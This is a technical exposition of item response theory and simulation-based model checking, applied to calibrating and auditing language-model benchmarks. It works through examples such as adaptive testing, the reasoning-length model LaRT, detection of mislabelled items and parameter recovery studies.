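$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,[1 - P_j(\theta)]$$

In the two-parameter logistic model, an item with discrimination $a_j$ provides the most information, $a_j^2/4$, when its difficulty matches the test-taker's ability. If answers are independent given ability (local independence), the information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one over the square root of the total.

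At an ability of 0.80, the three questions contribute 0.12, 0.21 and 0.25. The total is 0.58, which gives a standard error of 1.31. The usual 95% interval runs from about −1.8 to 3.4. At the bottom of that range, a respondent would probably fail even the easiest question, and at the top would pass the hardest nine times out of ten. (With only three answers, the interval itself is rough, because the formula is an approximation for long tests.)

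To cut the standard error to 0.3, a tester needs total information of about 11. That takes 45 Rasch questions that match the respondent's ability perfectly, or 12 equally matched questions with a discrimination of 2. A question with a difficulty of −3 would add only 0.02, because this respondent would almost certainly get it right. A 25% chance of guessing correctly also reduces the information a perfectly matched question with a discrimination of 1 provides, from 0.25 to 0.15.

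The standard error differs between respondents who take the same test, and a single reliability figure does not show this difference. The standard error is calculated as if the item parameters were known, although analysts have usually estimated them.

### Estimating the items

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) divides the use of IRT on language models into two phases. In calibration, many models answer all the questions, and the analyst uses their answers to estimate the item parameters, including difficulty. In adaptive testing, a new model answers only selected questions. Calibration takes more computation because the number of answers needed is the number of models times the number of questions.

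Joint calibration treats every ability and every difficulty as unknown and chooses the values that make the whole table of answers most probable. With a fixed set of items, this method gives wrong difficulties even with unlimited respondents. A test with two Rasch items shows why. Only respondents who get exactly one item right provide any information about which is harder. Among them, the log odds that their correct answer was to the easier item equal the true difference in difficulty. But the joint method places their ability midway between the two estimated difficulties, so its equations set those log odds equal to half the estimated difference. The estimated difference must therefore be twice the true one to match the data. If the items are really 1 unit apart, the estimate approaches 2 units as the number of respondents grows.

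The usual remedy is to treat abilities as draws from a population and average over them, which leaves only the item and population parameters to estimate. Chen and colleagues describe this marginal method as standard in modern applications. They also show that the fault in the joint method shrinks when the numbers of items and respondents are both large. The joint method can therefore be a reasonable shortcut for a benchmark with thousands of questions, if enough models are tested.

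### Zero, unit and rotation

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always imply different distributions of data. None of these models is identifiable without further constraints. In the three-question example, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes the difficulties to 0, 1 and 2 and the estimate to 1.80. Every probability stays the same, because it depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. In the 2PL, the unit of the scale is arbitrary as well as its zero point, since doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations also leaves every probability the same.

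Analysts choose the ability scale's zero and unit by convention, often by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 0 then means average for the group, so if stronger respondents join and the analyst resets the scale, everyone else's number falls. Takayama and Shimizu set the scale separately for each MMLU subject, so a model with an ability of 1 in abstract algebra and 1 in psychology is not necessarily equally good at both.

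With several factors, the directions are arbitrary too. Take the mathematics test, with loadings of 0.7 on ability $C$ and 0.6 on test-taking skill $N$, and a second test that depends only on test-taking skill. An equally good description uses two other uncorrelated factors, a blend of $C$ and $N$ and whatever is left over:

| | Loading on $C$ | Loading on $N$ | Loading on the blend | Loading on the remainder |
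|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Second test | 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

In the first description, the mathematics test measures a mix of two things and the other test measures only one. The second description reverses this. Both descriptions imply that the tests correlate at 0.36 and that each has the same variance as before, so more respondents would not help anyone choose between the descriptions.

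Researchers can rule out such rotations by stating in advance which items depend on which factors and setting the other loadings to zero. If they don't know which items depend on which factors, they usually pick the rotation with the most loadings near zero, because they prefer simple descriptions. Some zeros only select one of several equivalent descriptions, so they are a convention, like the choice of zero on the ability scale. Any further zeros restrict which correlations the model allows, so the data can contradict it.

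### Causes and composites

In all the models so far, the latent variable produces the answers. Principal components analysis, a common way to summarise many scores, instead computes a composite of the scores, like the index of socio-economic status. This composite, called the first component, is the weighted sum that has the largest variance. For two standardised scores with any positive correlation $r$, the first component is always their sum (up to rescaling), and it accounts for $(1 + r)/2$ of the total variance. This is true whether the scores correlate because of a common cause, because one affects the other, or because of how someone chose the sample.

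Data can contradict a factor model. If a single factor accounts for the correlations among four tests, then $r_{12}r_{34}$ must equal $r_{13}r_{24}$, apart from sampling error. Extracting a principal component doesn't test any such prediction, so finding one is not evidence of a cause.

In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) complains that personality researchers ignored this distinction. Principal components analyses of personality tests often return five components, the "Big Five", which prominent researchers interpreted as biologically based tendencies that influence behaviour. When some of the same researchers fitted a five-factor causal model in 1996, it did not match the data, and they concluded that the method of fitting causal models was flawed. Borsboom thought the problem was their interpretation of the components. The poor fit doesn't prove that the five traits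 don't exist, since the researchers may only have set the wrong loadings to zero, but it does mean that the components alone could not establish the causal claim.

A model's good fit does not prove that a latent variable causes the answers. Chen and colleagues describe a model with no latent variables, in which pairs of answers depend directly on each other. It implies exactly the same distribution of answers as a two-parameter logistic (2PL) model with several abilities that follow a particular distribution. To tell the two models apart, a researcher needs other evidence, such as an experiment that changes one answer and checks whether the others change.

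### AI systems as respondents

A large exam may have hundreds of thousands of candidates and fewer than a hundred questions, whereas an AI benchmark typically has many questions and few models to answer them. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of respondents, and the error in abilities shrank with the square root of the number of items. An evaluator who calibrates MMLU's 14,042 questions on 100 models therefore gets ability estimates that look very precise but depend on poorly known item parameters.

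Even 100 models may amount to far fewer independent respondents, because developers build many of them from the same base model or training data. The same concern applies to the 6,544 entries in Takayama and Shimizu's dataset. When they plotted ability against the average probability of a right answer in one subject, the models fell into distinct bands, one made up mostly of descendants of the Mistral models. The bands nearly merged when the average gave more weight to the more discriminating questions. This isn't evidence that the families are alike, because the equation that estimates ability forces the weighted averages to track the ability estimates closely.

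An evaluator can ask an AI system the same question many times in separate sessions, which wouldn't work with a person who remembers the last attempt. But the repeated answers all come from one respondent, so they can't show how a different system would do.

Some AI systems also provide the probability they assign to each answer option, which people cannot do. Right-or-wrong marking would count a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.95 and one that gives it 0.55 as equally correct. In the simulations, adding 50 respondents with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong marks improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong marks. The simulations assumed that both kinds of data have the same expected value, but this did not hold in real data. For 22 models with both kinds of record, the right-or-wrong marks tended to produce higher ability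 estimates. Much of the gap probably comes from the marking, since a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 and always picks its most probable option scores 0.6 when marked by probability and 1 when marked right or wrong.

### Choosing the next question

Fluid Benchmarking uses the information formula to reduce the cost of testing a language model repeatedly during training. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) first fitted a 2PL to the results of 102 language models, separately for each of six benchmarks. They left out fine-tuned and merged models, whose similarity could have skewed the item parameters, and all relatives of the models they planned to test. Then they tested a new model one question at a time. After each answer, they re-estimated its ability and chose the remaining question with the most information at that estimate,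 so a right answer generally led to a harder question.

They tried this on saved versions of six open models from different stages of training, 2,802 combinations of version and benchmark in all. One measure of success was how closely a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that is supposed to test the same capability. The other was how much the score jumped about between successive versions. Lower is better for both:

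| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 100 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random items, 2PL ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive items, 2PL ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

With 100 questions, most of the improvement in ranking came from replacing accuracy with the 2PL ability, while choosing questions adaptively produced most of the improvement in stability. Adaptive tests of 50 questions even beat accuracy on the full benchmarks, partly because the method avoids questions with low discrimination, many of which have wrong answer keys. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

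The ranking result is only limited evidence about validity. It rests on two pairs of benchmarks, and two multiple-choice tests may agree partly because both reward skill at multiple choice. Hofmann and colleagues kept the benchmarks separate because, in one case, a single scale hid what they wanted to measure. Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training, as measured by its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. But when they fitted one ability to all six benchmarks together, the model's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend.

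Adaptive testing also depends on up-to-date calibration. The questions that none of the 102 models could answer all received the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model would soon reach those questions, and the test could not use the fitted parameters to rank them by difficulty.

### Adding the length of the reasoning

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, tried to get more information from each answer by also recording how much reasoning a language model writes before it. Their statistical model, LaRT, gives every respondent two latent variables, an ability and a "speed". The chance of a right answer depends only on ability, through an S-shaped curve. The logarithm of the reasoning length follows a linear factor model in which greater speed means shorter reasoning. The analyst estimates the correlation $\rho$ between ability and speed from the data.

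Xu and colleagues proved that LaRT is identifiable if at least three items have non-zero discrimination for ability, at least three have it for speed, and each set of discriminations has a positive sum. The number three comes up for the same reason as in the example with three correlated tests. Reversing the sign of every ability and every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged, and requiring positive sums rules out the reversed solution. *Scalable Learning of Item Response Theory Models* (2024) makes the more common assumption that every discrimination is positive. Requiring only a positive sum is useful for benchmarks, where a wrong answer key can make an item's discrimination negative.

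How much can reasoning length add? In LaRT, the precision of an ability estimate is

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2} + \text{the information from the answers}$$

If $\rho$ is 0, the first term is 1, which comes from the assumed distribution of abilities. If $\rho$ is −0.8, the term is 2.78. The gain of 1.78 is equivalent to adding about three well-matched items with a discrimination of 1 on LaRT's scale. Because the gain doesn't grow with the length of the test, it helps noticeably on a 30-question competition exam but makes little difference on a 500-question benchmark.

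Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. They used two styles of prompt and counted each model under each prompt as a separate respondent, which gave them 138 respondents after exclusions, though results from the same model are hardly independent. On all four sets, more capable models wrote longer reasoning. When they predicted answers to held-out questions, the mean absolute error was 0.183 for LaRT and 0.269 for ordinary IRT. They also calibrated each method on fewer respondents and compared the results with that method's own estimates from all 140 respondents. With 50 respondents, LaRT did better, and the ordinary IRT estimates became unusable. An item's estimated discrimination is infinite if every model above average solves it and every model below average fails it. With 75 respondents, LaRT did slightly worse than ordinary IRT.

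It is less clear whether reasoning length should affect the score. On the 2025 AIME, one Qwen model solved 15 problems and another solved 14 with longer reasoning. Ordinary IRT ranked the first model higher, but LaRT, which also uses reasoning length, reversed the order. This is sensible if longer reasoning usually goes with higher ability. But some models reason at length and still get the answer wrong, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and under LaRT a model could gain credit just for writing more.

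### Finding faulty questions

Researchers can also use the same measurement models to check the test. If the answer key tends to mark strong respondents wrong and weaker ones right on a question, the key may be at fault. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this pattern in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 AI models. They chose the AI models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more.

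They used a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling to the 3PL, the probability that an arbitrarily strong respondent gives the keyed answer. After estimating the models' abilities, they fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once at 0. If the fit is better with the ceiling at 0, more able models are less likely to give the keyed answer, and the item is worth checking. One such item was about business etiquette in Japan, and the answer marked as better in the benchmark was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

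The method flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% of those with a clear verdict were mislabelled. Of all the flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. A much simpler check, counting how many of the ten strongest models gave a different answer from the answer key, did nearly as well, at 91.5% for its top 200. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, produced the verdicts by weighing the judgements of several strong models, so they may share the blind spots of the models whose answers were used to flag the items. Land and Bikel checked the top items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld the key when it should have classified the question as subjective.

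The number of respondents also matters. Precision among the top 100 items stayed at 97% when Land and Bikel halved the panel to 57 models, but fell to 85% with 15 models and 71% with 7.

Which models are on the panel can matter as much as how many. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran six models 20 times on every question, ranked the models by overall performance, and flagged questions on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, they flagged 3.8% of the questions when all six models came from the Qwen2.5 family and 28.1% when the models came from different families. The likelier explanation for most of the extra flags is that models from different families do not share a single order of ability. Errors in the answer key could explain most of them only if the Qwen2.5 models somehow shared those errors.

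Even a perfect fit would leave some cases where the answer key could be either right or wrong. On a hard question with a tempting wrong answer, weak models may guess at random and sometimes choose the right option, while stronger models all choose the tempting one. A wrong key would produce the same pattern of answers, so someone has to work out the correct answer to check the key.

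## Testing recovery on simulated data

Joint calibration of a test with two Rasch questions gives an estimated difference in difficulty that is twice the true difference. An analyst can't discover this from real answers alone, because the true difficulties are unknown. But the analyst can simulate answers from 100,000 respondents to two questions set 1 unit apart, then fit the model to those answers. The estimated difference comes out close to 2, so the analyst can identify the method's error before using it on real people or AI systems.

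To test what psychologists call parameter recovery, researchers simulate data with known parameters, refit the model and compare the estimates with the true values. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, consider this a crucial part of any analysis that relies on a model. When recovery fails, they suspect a bug in the code, which in their experience is fairly likely, or an experiment with too little data for the model.

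### The procedure

1. Choose true values for the parameters, such as an ability for each simulated respondent and a difficulty for each item.
2. Generate answers from the model's formula. For a Rasch respondent one unit above an item's difficulty, the computer records a right answer with probability 0.73.
3. Fit the model to these answers with the same code and settings as for the real data.
4. Put the estimates and the true values on the same scale. This step is necessary for item response models because their zero, and sometimes their unit, is arbitrary.
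5. Compare the estimates with the true values.
6. Repeat with new random numbers, and usually with new true values.

The parameter values chosen in the first step can determine the result, because a model may recover small values well and large ones badly. Wilson and Collins advise analysts who have already fitted real data to simulate over the range of the fitted values. Analysts using a published model can take the range from earlier studies, and those with a new model should simulate over as wide a range as possible.

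Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, give a scheme for planning the whole exercise. They call it ADEMP, for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. Here is how it might look for an evaluator who wants to calibrate a benchmark of 500 questions on 60 language models:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Aims | Find out whether 60 language models are enough |
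| Data-generating mechanisms | Answers from a 2PL for 30, 60 and 120 simulated language models, with item parameters like those of an earlier benchmark |
| Estimands | The difficulty of each question |
| Methods | Joint and marginal calibration |
| Performance measures | Bias, root mean squared error and interval coverage |

Naming the estimand prevents unfair comparisons. Average accuracy and 2PL ability are different quantities, so a gap between them does not show that either method is biased. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from a 2015 volume of a medical statistics journal. Of the 64 studies that aimed to estimate some quantity, 51 specified it. The true values were often arbitrary too, since 69 of the 97 studies that simulated from a parametric model did not base them on any data.

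Researchers running a simulation can choose conditions that favour a particular method. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* adapts ADEMP for psychologists and adds a template for preregistering the plan, which makes such choices easier to spot.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Many recovery studies report the correlation between true and estimated values. Suppose three respondents have true abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and the model estimates them as −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The correlation is 1, because the estimates lie on a straight line when plotted against the true values. But the weakest respondent's estimate is 0.8 too high, the middle one's is 0.3 too high and the strongest one's is 0.2 too low.

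Two other measures pick this up. Bias is the average error, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is the typical size of an error whatever its sign:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i), \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)^2}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a true value and $\hat\theta_i$ is its estimate. The bias in the example is $(0.8 + 0.3 - 0.2)/3 = 0.3$, and the RMSE is $\sqrt{(0.64 + 0.09 + 0.04)/3}$, or about 0.51. Removing the bias by subtracting 0.3 from every estimate would still leave an RMSE of 0.41, because the estimates span only 1 unit but the true abilities span 2 units.

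The RMSE therefore depends on how the analyst aligns the scales. Analysts commonly give the estimates the same mean and standard deviation as the true values. In the example, this would turn the estimates into exactly −1, 0 and 1, and the RMSE would fall to zero. This is fair if the zero and the unit are both arbitrary, but if the model fixes either of them, the alignment removes a real error.

Averaging errors over respondents can also hide errors that cancel out. Morris and colleagues define bias as the average error over many simulated datasets with the same true value. An analyst can calculate this bias separately for a weak, an average and a strong respondent to check whether the model pulls estimates of extreme abilities towards the middle.

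Coverage is the share of simulated datasets in which the interval around the estimate contains the true value. For a 95% interval, it should be about 95%. Coverage can be too low because the intervals are too narrow or because the estimates are biased. If the estimates are biased, more data makes coverage worse. For example, if an estimate has a bias of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.3, the usual 95% interval contains the true value 83% of the time. With nine times as much data, the standard error falls to 0.1 and coverage falls to 15%, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

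All these measures are themselves estimates, because the analyst runs a limited number of simulations. The resulting uncertainty is called Monte Carlo error. For coverage $p$ over $R$ simulated datasets, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{R}}$$

With a true coverage of 95% and 100 datasets, the Monte Carlo standard error of the estimated coverage is 2.2 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 92% would be weak evidence of a fault. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes 1,900 datasets. In the review by Morris and colleagues, 93 of the 100 articles did not mention Monte Carlo error, and only four gave any reason for the number of datasets they used.

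Some fits may also fail to produce an estimate. Morris and colleagues recommend reporting how often this happens before anything else. The failures probably depend on the data, so leaving them out can make a method look better than it is.

### Recovering how people learn

Wilson and Collins illustrate the procedure with a gambling task. A participant chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, one of which pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%. The participant does not know these rates at first. In the model, the learner keeps a value $Q$ for each machine, starting at zero, and updates it after each play:

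$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

The reward $r$ is 1 or 0. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is how far the value moves towards the latest outcome. The learner then chooses the first machine with probability

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(Q_1 - Q_2)}}$$

This is the same logistic curve as in item response theory, with the difference in value replacing ability minus difficulty. The parameter $\beta$ sets how consistent the choices are. At zero the learner chooses at random, and at very high values it nearly always takes the machine that currently seems better.

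Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 learners. They drew each learning rate evenly from 0 to 1 and each consistency from an exponential distribution, apparently with a mean of 10. They then estimated both parameters from each learner's choices by maximum likelihood. The estimates agreed fairly well with the true values overall, but the consistency estimates were good only between about 1 and 10. Outside that range, the learning rate estimates were also more often off by more than 0.25. If the mean was 10, nearly half of the simulated learners fell outside that range.

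Both failures follow from the formula. When consistency is close to zero, the learner's values barely affect its choices, so the choices contain almost no information about how the learner updates those values. When consistency is high, its exact value is hard to estimate. Suppose the learner's values have settled at 0.8 and 0.2. A learner with a consistency of 10 picks the worse machine two or three times in 1,000 trials, and one with a consistency of 20 practically never does. We can see from the data that both are very consistent, but we can hardly tell them apart.

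Whether this matters depends on the participants. The task is adequate if fitting real people gives consistencies between 2 and 6, but if many come out near 20, a different task would work better. A test that is too easy has the same problem, because it can't separate its strongest respondents. If the machines paid out on 55% and 45% of plays, and the learner's values settled at those rates, the two highly consistent learners would choose the better machine 73% and 88% of the time, which would make them easy to tell apart.

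Errors in two parameters can also offset each other. After a first rewarded play, the chosen machine has a value of $\alpha$ and the other a value of 0, so the chance of repeating the choice depends only on the product $\alpha\beta$. A learner with a learning rate of 0.2 and a consistency of 5 repeats it 73% of the time, and so does one with a learning rate of 0.5 and a consistency of 2. The two begin to differ after a second reward, when the chances are 86% and 82%. With few trials, estimates that are too high for the learning rate and too low for the consistency can therefore fit nearly as well as the true values.

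Wilson and Collins recommend checking for trade-offs between parameters by drawing the true values independently and testing whether the estimates correlate. If they do, the fitting has created the correlation. A researcher who skipped this check might find the same correlation among real participants and report that fast learners choose erratically. Rewriting the model or redesigning the task sometimes removes the trade-off. If neither does, the researcher should report the trade-off.

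### Recovering the model itself

Researchers often fit several models and keep the one that fits best. They can test this choice in the same way, by simulating data from each model, fitting all the models to every dataset and counting how often the right one fits best. The counts form a confusion matrix, with rows for the model that generated the data and columns for the model that fitted best.

Wilson and Collins did this for five models of the gambling task:

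- random choice, possibly with a preference for one machine
- repeating a choice after a reward and switching after none, with some noise
- the learning model above
- a habit model, in which the learner tends to repeat recent choices whatever their outcome
- a combination of learning and habit.

They ran 100 simulations of 1,000 trials each and used the Bayesian information criterion to pick the best model. This criterion rewards fit and penalises each extra parameter. With 1,000 trials, an extra parameter improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 3.5.

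Random choice won every time it had generated the data, but the combined model won only 30% of the time when it was the true one. A win for the combined model is nevertheless more trustworthy. If the five models are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the winning model generated the data is 97% when the combined model wins and 54% when random choice wins.

This follows from the columns of the matrix. Random choice also wins on many datasets from the other four models, when their simulated learners choose so inconsistently that a simple model fits about as well. Its chances of winning on those models' data add up to about 0.85, and $1/(1 + 0.85)$ is 0.54. The combined model has four parameters, and its chances of winning when another model is true add up to only about 0.01, so the same calculation gives $0.30/(0.30 + 0.01)$, or 0.97.

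These figures depend on the simulated learners. When Wilson and Collins added 1 to every consistency parameter, the choices became less noisy and the models became much easier to distinguish. The matrix also covers only the models included in it, so a model can outperform all the others and still describe people's choices poorly.

### Checking the stated uncertainty

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible parameter values, and combines it with the data to produce a posterior, the distribution of values that are plausible afterwards. For example, the normal distribution of abilities that analysts assume in item response models is a prior. The posterior is usually impossible to calculate exactly, so software draws a sample of values from it, and the sampling can go wrong without any obvious sign.

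One simulated dataset is not enough to reveal this, as Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, show with a small example. The parameter has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the analyst measures it once with an error variance of 1. Let the true value be 0 and the measurement 2.1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the truth is 1.5 standard deviations away. Now suppose that faulty code sets both variances to 10. The mean is the same but the standard deviation is 2.24, and the truth is only half a standard deviation away. Judged on this dataset, the faulty code did better. (Talts and colleagues give the standard deviations as 0.5 and 5, but those are the variances.)

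Their remedy, simulation-based calibration, uses many simulated datasets. For each one, the analyst draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, and has the software draw a sample of values from the posterior. The number of sampled values below the true value is the true value's rank. If the software is correct, the true value and the sampled values have the same distribution given the data, so every rank is equally likely. With three sampled values, there are four possible ranks, and each should occur a quarter of the time.

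The analyst repeats this and plots the ranks in a histogram. Correct software produces a flat histogram. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls outside the range of the sampled values too often, and the histogram is high at both ends. If they are too wide, the histogram is high in the middle. If the sampled values are systematically too low, high ranks are too common.

Talts and colleagues tried this on a simple linear regression with 10,000 simulated datasets and 100 sampled values for each. The distribution of ranks was flat for a standard sampling method, but a faster approximate method badly underestimated the slope. On a single real dataset, the faster method's answer would have looked plausible.

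Flat ranks can also come from software that ignores the data. If the software always returns the prior, the true value and the sampled values come from the same distribution, so the ranks of every parameter are uniform. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) showed in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that the check can detect this, which many researchers had thought impossible, if the analyst also ranks quantities that depend on the data. An especially useful one is the likelihood, which is how probable a parameter value makes the simulated data. The true value usually makes the data more probable than a random value from the prior does, so if the software ignores the data, the true value's likelihood ranks near the top too often.

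Correct posteriors can still be of little use for measuring individuals. In the example with one measurement, correct software passes the check, and its best estimate of the parameter is half the measurement. The estimates correlate at only 0.71 with the true values, and a respondent whose true value is 2 gets an average estimate of 1. The posterior represents the uncertainty correctly, but an evaluator who needs precise scores also has to look at the RMSE.

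### Two recovery studies of language models

Takayama and Shimizu tested whether their method could combine right-or-wrong marks with the probabilities that language models assign to the correct option. They simulated 100 language models answering 100 questions and repeated the simulation 100 times. The models' true abilities followed a normal distribution, and the questions' discriminations ranged from 0.5 to 2 and their difficulties from −2 to 2. For each model and question, they generated five marks and five probabilities.

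Errors were smallest with probabilities alone and largest with right-or-wrong marks alone. They were intermediate when about half of the language models had probabilities and the rest had marks. Using both for every model reduced errors further, but they were still larger than with probabilities alone, despite twice as many measurements. Adding respondents with right-or-wrong marks to 100 respondents with probabilities also made the item estimates worse at first.

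More data can make estimates worse here because the method weights every measurement equally. When the chance of a right answer is 0.5, a right-or-wrong mark has a variance of 0.25, while the simulated probabilities had a variance of about 0.012. The plain average of one of each has a variance of $(0.25 + 0.012)/4$, or about 0.066, more than five times that of the probability alone. Weighting the measurements by their precision might avoid this, and Takayama and Shimizu suggest it for future work.

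The size of the advantage depends on that variance of 0.012, which Takayama and Shimizu chose because other researchers have found that the probabilities vary little when a language model answers the same question again. But a benchmark question can suit one model better than another of equal ability, and repeating the question does not reveal that variation. In the simulation, a model's probability differed from the 2PL curve only by random noise that was independent across repetitions.

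The simulated questions also discriminated better than many real ones. When Takayama and Shimizu fitted the 57 subjects of MMLU, 3,697 of the 14,042 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero, and in 12 subjects the average was below 0.5, the lowest value in the simulation. The simulation therefore gives little evidence about recovery for the questions that would be hardest to calibrate. The standard errors did closely match the actual spread of the estimates across simulations, which is useful for questions and language models like the simulated ones.

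Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, chose their true values differently. They had 17 open language models grade pupils' and students' short answers to science questions from the SciEntsBank and Beetle collections. Each model put every answer into one of five categories, such as "correct" or "contradictory", and was right if it agreed with the experts. The models are the respondents, the answers are the items, and an item's difficulty is how hard it is to grade. Cong and colleagues fitted a Rasch model with an extra term for how well each grader handles each question, because gradings of answers to the same question are not independent.

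They then treated the fitted values as the truth, simulated new gradings from them, refitted the model, and repeated this 10 times. They also split the real data in half and compared the estimates from the two halves. They split the student answers to check the ability estimates and the graders to check the difficulty estimates.

| | Recovery: correlation | Recovery: RMSE | Real halves: correlation |
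|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, SciEntsBank | 0.999 | 0.029 | 0.996 |
| Ability, Beetle | 0.998 | 0.036 | 0.994 |
| Difficulty, SciEntsBank | 0.896 | 0.505 | 0.791 |
| Difficulty, Beetle | 0.895 | 0.497 | 0.786 |

Abilities are much easier to recover than difficulties because each grader marks many answers, while each answer has only 17 graders. An error of 0.5 is almost half the standard deviation of the difficulties, so the estimates can separate easy answers from hard ones but can't reliably rank answers of similar difficulty.

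The RMSE adds little evidence beyond the correlation, because Cong and colleagues first rescaled the recovered values to have the same mean and standard deviation as the originals. After this rescaling, the RMSE always equals the standard deviation times $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, where $r$ is the correlation. A Rasch model has an arbitrary zero but a fixed unit, so matching the means would have been enough. Matching the standard deviations as well hides any compression of the scale, which is a real possibility here because the fitting procedure penalises values far from zero.

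Starting from fitted values ensures that the simulation covers a realistic range, as Wilson and Collins advise. But the simulated graders behave exactly as the fitted model prescribes, and a rough calculation suggests that the real ones don't. A correlation of 0.896 with the truth implies a reliability of about 0.80 for difficulties based on 17 graders. Halving the number of graders should lower this to about 0.67, yet the halves of the real panel agreed at 0.79. One explanation is that the penalty made the fitted difficulties less spread out than the real ones. Another is that related language models make the same mistakes, and 16 of the 17 graders come from just five families. If so, the agreement between the halves exaggerates how reliable the difficulties would be with unrelated graders.

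### When recovery succeeds

A parameter can be recovered well within one session without describing a lasting trait. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, examined this for the race version of the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort faces and words as quickly as they can. Its designers meant it to reveal associations such as a link between "white" and "good". Elder and colleagues fitted two models that separate such associations from the ability to find the correct response. They used six datasets in which a total of 2,036 participants took the test twice, between a few minutes and two years apart.

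Elder and colleagues used simulation to judge how reliably one session measured each parameter, and the two real sessions to judge how stable each parameter was. The parameters for finding the correct response were adequately recoverable and stable. The association parameters were modestly recoverable but not very stable. Either people's associations change with the situation, or they are lasting but the test measures them too noisily. Perfect recovery would have ruled out the second explanation, but only if the models describe how people produce their responses.

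In the artificial mathematics test, an analyst could fit a model with one latent variable to repeated sittings, simulate data from it and refit it to those data. Recovery can be excellent even though the latent variable mixes mathematical ability with test-taking skill. Successful recovery shows that the procedure works if the model is true. Because the simulated data came from the model, the result is not evidence that the model is true of the pupils.

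## When the model is wrong about how the answers arise

The econometrician Halbert White (1982) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* that, under general conditions, the estimate still settles on a fixed value as the data grow, even when some process other than the fitted model produced the data. That value brings the model as close as possible to the true process, but it may not be the value the analyst wanted to know.

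### The closest wrong answer

"Close" has a technical meaning here. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average amount by which the log-probability of an observation under the true process exceeds its log-probability under the model. If an answer is right with probability $p$ in reality and $q$ according to the model, the divergence is

$$D = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. With a true probability of $p = 0.286$ and a model probability of $q = 0.047$, it is 0.31 nats per answer. After ten answers, the data are typically about 20 times as probable under the true process as under the model.

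Stanford University's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) explain why maximum likelihood leads to the smallest divergence. The method picks the parameter value that gives the data the highest average log-probability. As the data grow, this average approaches a constant minus the divergence. The constant is the same for every parameter value, so maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the divergence.

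Suppose every question on a multiple-choice test has a known difficulty of 0 and a 25% chance of a lucky guess. The answers follow the three-parameter model with a discrimination of 1, but the analyst fits a Rasch model, which leaves out guessing. A respondent with an ability of −3 answers each question correctly with probability $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.047$, or about 29%. Under the Rasch model, someone with an ability of −0.92 would have that same probability, so the analyst estimates the respondent's ability as −0.92 instead of −3.

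Adding questions makes the wrong estimate look more certain. With 1,000 questions, the usual 95% interval runs from about −1.05 to −0.78, far from −3. A recovery study within the Rasch model would not reveal this error, because its simulated respondents never guess. Those at −3 would get about 47 of the 1,000 questions right, and their fitted abilities would come out at −3, give or take 0.15.

| True ability | Share of right answers | Where the Rasch model places the respondent |
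|---|---|---|
| −3 | 29% | −0.92 |
| −1 | 45% | −0.19 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.38 |
| 3 | 96% | 3.30 |

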